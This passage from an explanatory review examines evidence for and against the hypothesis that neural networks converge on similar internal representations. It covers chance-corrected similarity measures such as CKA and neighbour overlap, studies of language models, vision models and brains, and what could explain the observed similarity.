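which measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. Suppose 10% of scenes contain a cat, 20% contain a sofa and 6% contain both. Chance would give 2%, so the ratio is 3 and the similarity is about 1.1. If every scene had a photograph and a caption that both recorded everything in it, these frequencies would be the same in pictures and text, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities.

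Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, and it is hard to express a belief in free speech in a photograph. Agreement rose when the captions were more detailed, as the argument predicts. Huh and colleagues also worked out similarities between colours from how often they occur together, once in images and once in text. Both sets of similarities roughly matched how people perceive colours.

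They also point out that researchers often try to build systems that think like people and that, as Hooker argued, the available chips favour certain designs. Existing networks might therefore converge even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Correcting the measures for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can seem more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

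Wide networks can look similar by chance. When a network represents each item with many numbers, unrelated items tend to lie almost at right angles to one another. Every network's table of similarities between items then has large values where an item is compared with itself and small ones elsewhere. For purely random numbers, CKA, which compares these tables, comes to roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the width and *n* the number of items. In the models that Gröger and colleagues tested, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8, which would give random networks a CKA between 0.16 and 0.89. Real networks are less random, but their chance level still rises with width. The chance level for neighbour overlap is only *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, where *k* is the number of neighbours compared.

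The other is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the best match tends to score higher in deeper networks even if all the similarities are accidental.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one network, so that the cat in one may be paired with the lorry in the other, and search for the best match again. They repeat this many times to find a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time. The corrected score is

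(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

where *s* is the original score, or 0 if *s* is below the threshold. A CKA of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.5.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of models from three families of language models and five of vision models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. Before the correction, CKA rose steeply with the language model's ability, and the correlation was 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall shape of the space, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

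In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixes up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate them, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all the items with the shortest possible set of links and counts how many links two networks share. After the same correction for chance, agreement on these links also generally rose with the models' ability, so the convergence is not only local.

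Agreement on distances was much weaker. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log *D*<sub>1</sub> − log *D*<sub>2</sub>| / τ),

where *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and τ now sets how strict the test is. As they made the test stricter, the scores fell and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. But their strict settings are very demanding. If two lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 and less than a hundredth of 1% at τ = 0.01, which they call moderate. Networks could fail that test and still have quite similar distances.

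*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes that networks learn the same attributes of things but give them different weight. This explanation fits the three rectangles. Networks A, B and C all record an item's kind and size, but C puts far more weight on kind. With many items and attributes, the items that share the most attributes would usually be neighbours in every good network, even if the distances between them varied a lot from one network to another.

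### Language models and the untrained baseline

Models can also represent a question in similar ways and then process it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Most of their results come from the 14 smaller models. They divided each network at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be right. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

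Usama and Chang conclude that models process their inputs alike but reason differently. The drop is large, exceeding 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. But they measured it at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The final layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so some of the drop may come from differences in output rather than in reasoning.

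The models were also more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on those most of them solved (0.830). We would expect the opposite if representations became similar because the models represented the same reality. Mathematics did fit this expectation, with 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, though they admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

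Their most awkward result for the hypothesis is that untrained networks, whose weights are still random, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained networks have learned nothing, so neither a shared reality nor shared training data can explain their similarity. A CKA of 0.875 between trained models is poor evidence of convergence, because untrained networks score almost as high.

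Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the networks' design. The width effect may be a simpler explanation, as the untrained networks may have had little in common beyond wide layers. Many models of this size have layers 4,096 numbers wide, and with 800 problems the formula for random numbers gives a similarity of 0.84.

A small study from August 2026 supports this suspicion. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared four models using 24 pairs of related words or synonyms. For one pair of models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, the study also tested untrained copies:

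| Measure, middle layers | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Training made the two models far less alike as measured by CKA, but three to six times more alike as measured by neighbour overlap. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA after training to a few very large activations that dominate the measure. We would also expect a high CKA before training, because with only 48 words and layers several hundred numbers wide, even random networks would score above 0.9. Neighbour overlap is more trustworthy here, and it suggests that the two models learned something in common.

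The same study found that design predicted similarity, at least by CKA. Qwen2, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B come from different companies, but all three process text from left to right. Their CKA with one another was between 0.16 and 0.42. Their CKA with FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions, was never above 0.11. Neighbour overlap was inconclusive, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 among the three models and from 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5.

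Cárdenas Piepereit then trained small networks to translate one model's representation of a question into another's. For the three pairs of left-to-right models, the translation picked out the right question from 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, it did no better than chance. This is further evidence that design matters, but FLAN-T5 was the only one of the four models with a different design, and it had also been trained differently.

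Inserting the translated representation into the second model while it was writing had a detectable effect in only one of the three left-to-right pairs. In that pair, the right question could be identified from the output in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none when an unrelated question was inserted. So two models can have representations similar enough to translate even if one can't use the other's.

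### Vision networks and brains

Brains are a harder test of convergence, because they differ from artificial networks in much more than layout. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues used 62 pictures of objects to compare nine network designs with scans of the human inferior temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects. All the designs predicted its activity well after the researchers trained them and fitted them to the brain data.

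Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, found a weaker match between 14 convolutional networks and human vision. Some of the networks fully captured the early stages of human vision for real objects, but none fully captured the later stages, whatever its design or training. The two studies' results may differ partly because of the fitting, which lets researchers give more weight to the parts of a network that resemble the brain.

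In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues published a much larger comparison of vision networks with human brain activity, varying design, task and training data separately. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) cites this and other work for the finding that training data and task often matter more than design.

Mahner and colleagues reused most of Conwell's networks to study what the networks have in common. They showed 162 vision models 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, and broke down each model's pattern of similarities between the pictures into 50 dimensions. One dimension might group animals together, and another might group things of the same colour. They scored each dimension by how consistently it turned up in the other models, with 1 meaning a perfect match in all of them.

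The highest score was 0.54. The dimensions that recurred most mainly represented kinds of object, while most of the rarest ones made no sense to human raters. Among 64 models trained on the same images for the same task, design had no statistically significant effect on how much a model shared with the others, though a moderate effect can't be ruled out. The amount of training data had no effect either. Among 25 copies of one network, however, recognising objects or scenes produced more widely shared dimensions than simpler visual tasks did.

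More accurate models did not share more (the correlation was −0.04), and neither did larger ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks converge as they become more capable, although Mahner and colleagues used a different measure and looked at only one layer of each model.

The dimensions that models share more widely also have more in common with brains. Models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of their choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for chance. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, similarly found that reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little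 effect on its similarity to human brain scans.

However, Mahner and colleagues found that the rarer dimensions contribute just as much to a model's own pattern of similarities. A researcher who compares networks only with brains will tend to miss these dimensions, where the networks differ most.

Width can also skew comparisons between language models and brains. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scan studies of language models and found that larger models generally predict brain activity better. But in one of those studies, by Lin and colleagues, this advantage shrank or even reversed after the researchers accounted for what untrained models of the same width could predict.

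### A shared world, shared data or a coarse measure

At least three things could explain why different networks look alike. They may have learned the structure of the same world, as Huh and colleagues believe. They may have learned from much the same data, which would also help explain why models from rival companies make the same mistakes. Or the measures may be too coarse to detect the differences between them.

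The coarse-measure explanation accounts for much of the evidence from CKA, but not for the neighbour overlap that survives shuffling and increases with training. Even so, the measures may still miss finer differences. *Representation Biases* notes that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, and that language models represent many complex features only weakly. Two systems could match on the strong features and differ on weak ones that affect their answers. Even an exact match would not show that they use the same algorithm. For example, the dispute over the clock and the pizza is about networks that all place numbers on circles.

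It is harder to tell whether models agree because they learn about the same world or because they train on similar data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and other text models agree more about common words than about rare ones. This fits both explanations, because a common word gives a model more evidence about the world and also appears more often in all the models' training text. Similar data may also help explain the match between vision and language models. That match looks like better evidence for a shared world, since one kind learned from pictures and the other from text, but people took most of the pictures and wrote the text, and they chose what to photograph and what to mention.

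Some philosophers think the shared-world explanation claims too much. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, borrow a problem from Jerry Fodor. If a network's state for "dog" also occurs in response to a horse in poor light, the state might represent dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Finding a second network with the same pattern of similarities would not settle which. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks become similar but argues that their representations can't converge on reality as Huh and colleagues define it, because that is a probability distribution over events, not a representation.

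The three explanations do make different predictions about networks trained on different data:

| Training data | If the cause is a shared world | If it is shared data | If it is a coarse measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records of the same world | Similarity stays high | Similarity falls | Similarity stays high |
| Records of unrelated worlds | Similarity falls | Similarity falls | Similarity stays high |

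Seven models in Mahner and colleagues' study come closest to the first row. They had the same design and task but different training sets, and they shared about as much with other models as with one another. However, all seven training sets came largely from the web and probably overlap. Simulated worlds with different objects and physical laws could supply the second row.

The networks in such an experiment would also need different designs, or the similarity might come from the design they share. Existing models are poorly suited to such an experiment because they usually differ in design, data and training all at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues therefore trained their own family of vision networks, varying the model, the training and the data independently, and compared them with human brain recordings. These were all vision transformers, so a full test would also have to include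 other designs.

Researchers can establish convergence only by building different systems, even though convergence is also an objection to building them. If a transformer, a state-space model and a quite different kind of network learned from separate records of the same world and still grouped things in the same way, that grouping would be a good candidate for one that the structure of the world would force any capable learner to adopt. If researchers studied only transformers, they couldn't tell whether the grouping was a peculiarity of that design.
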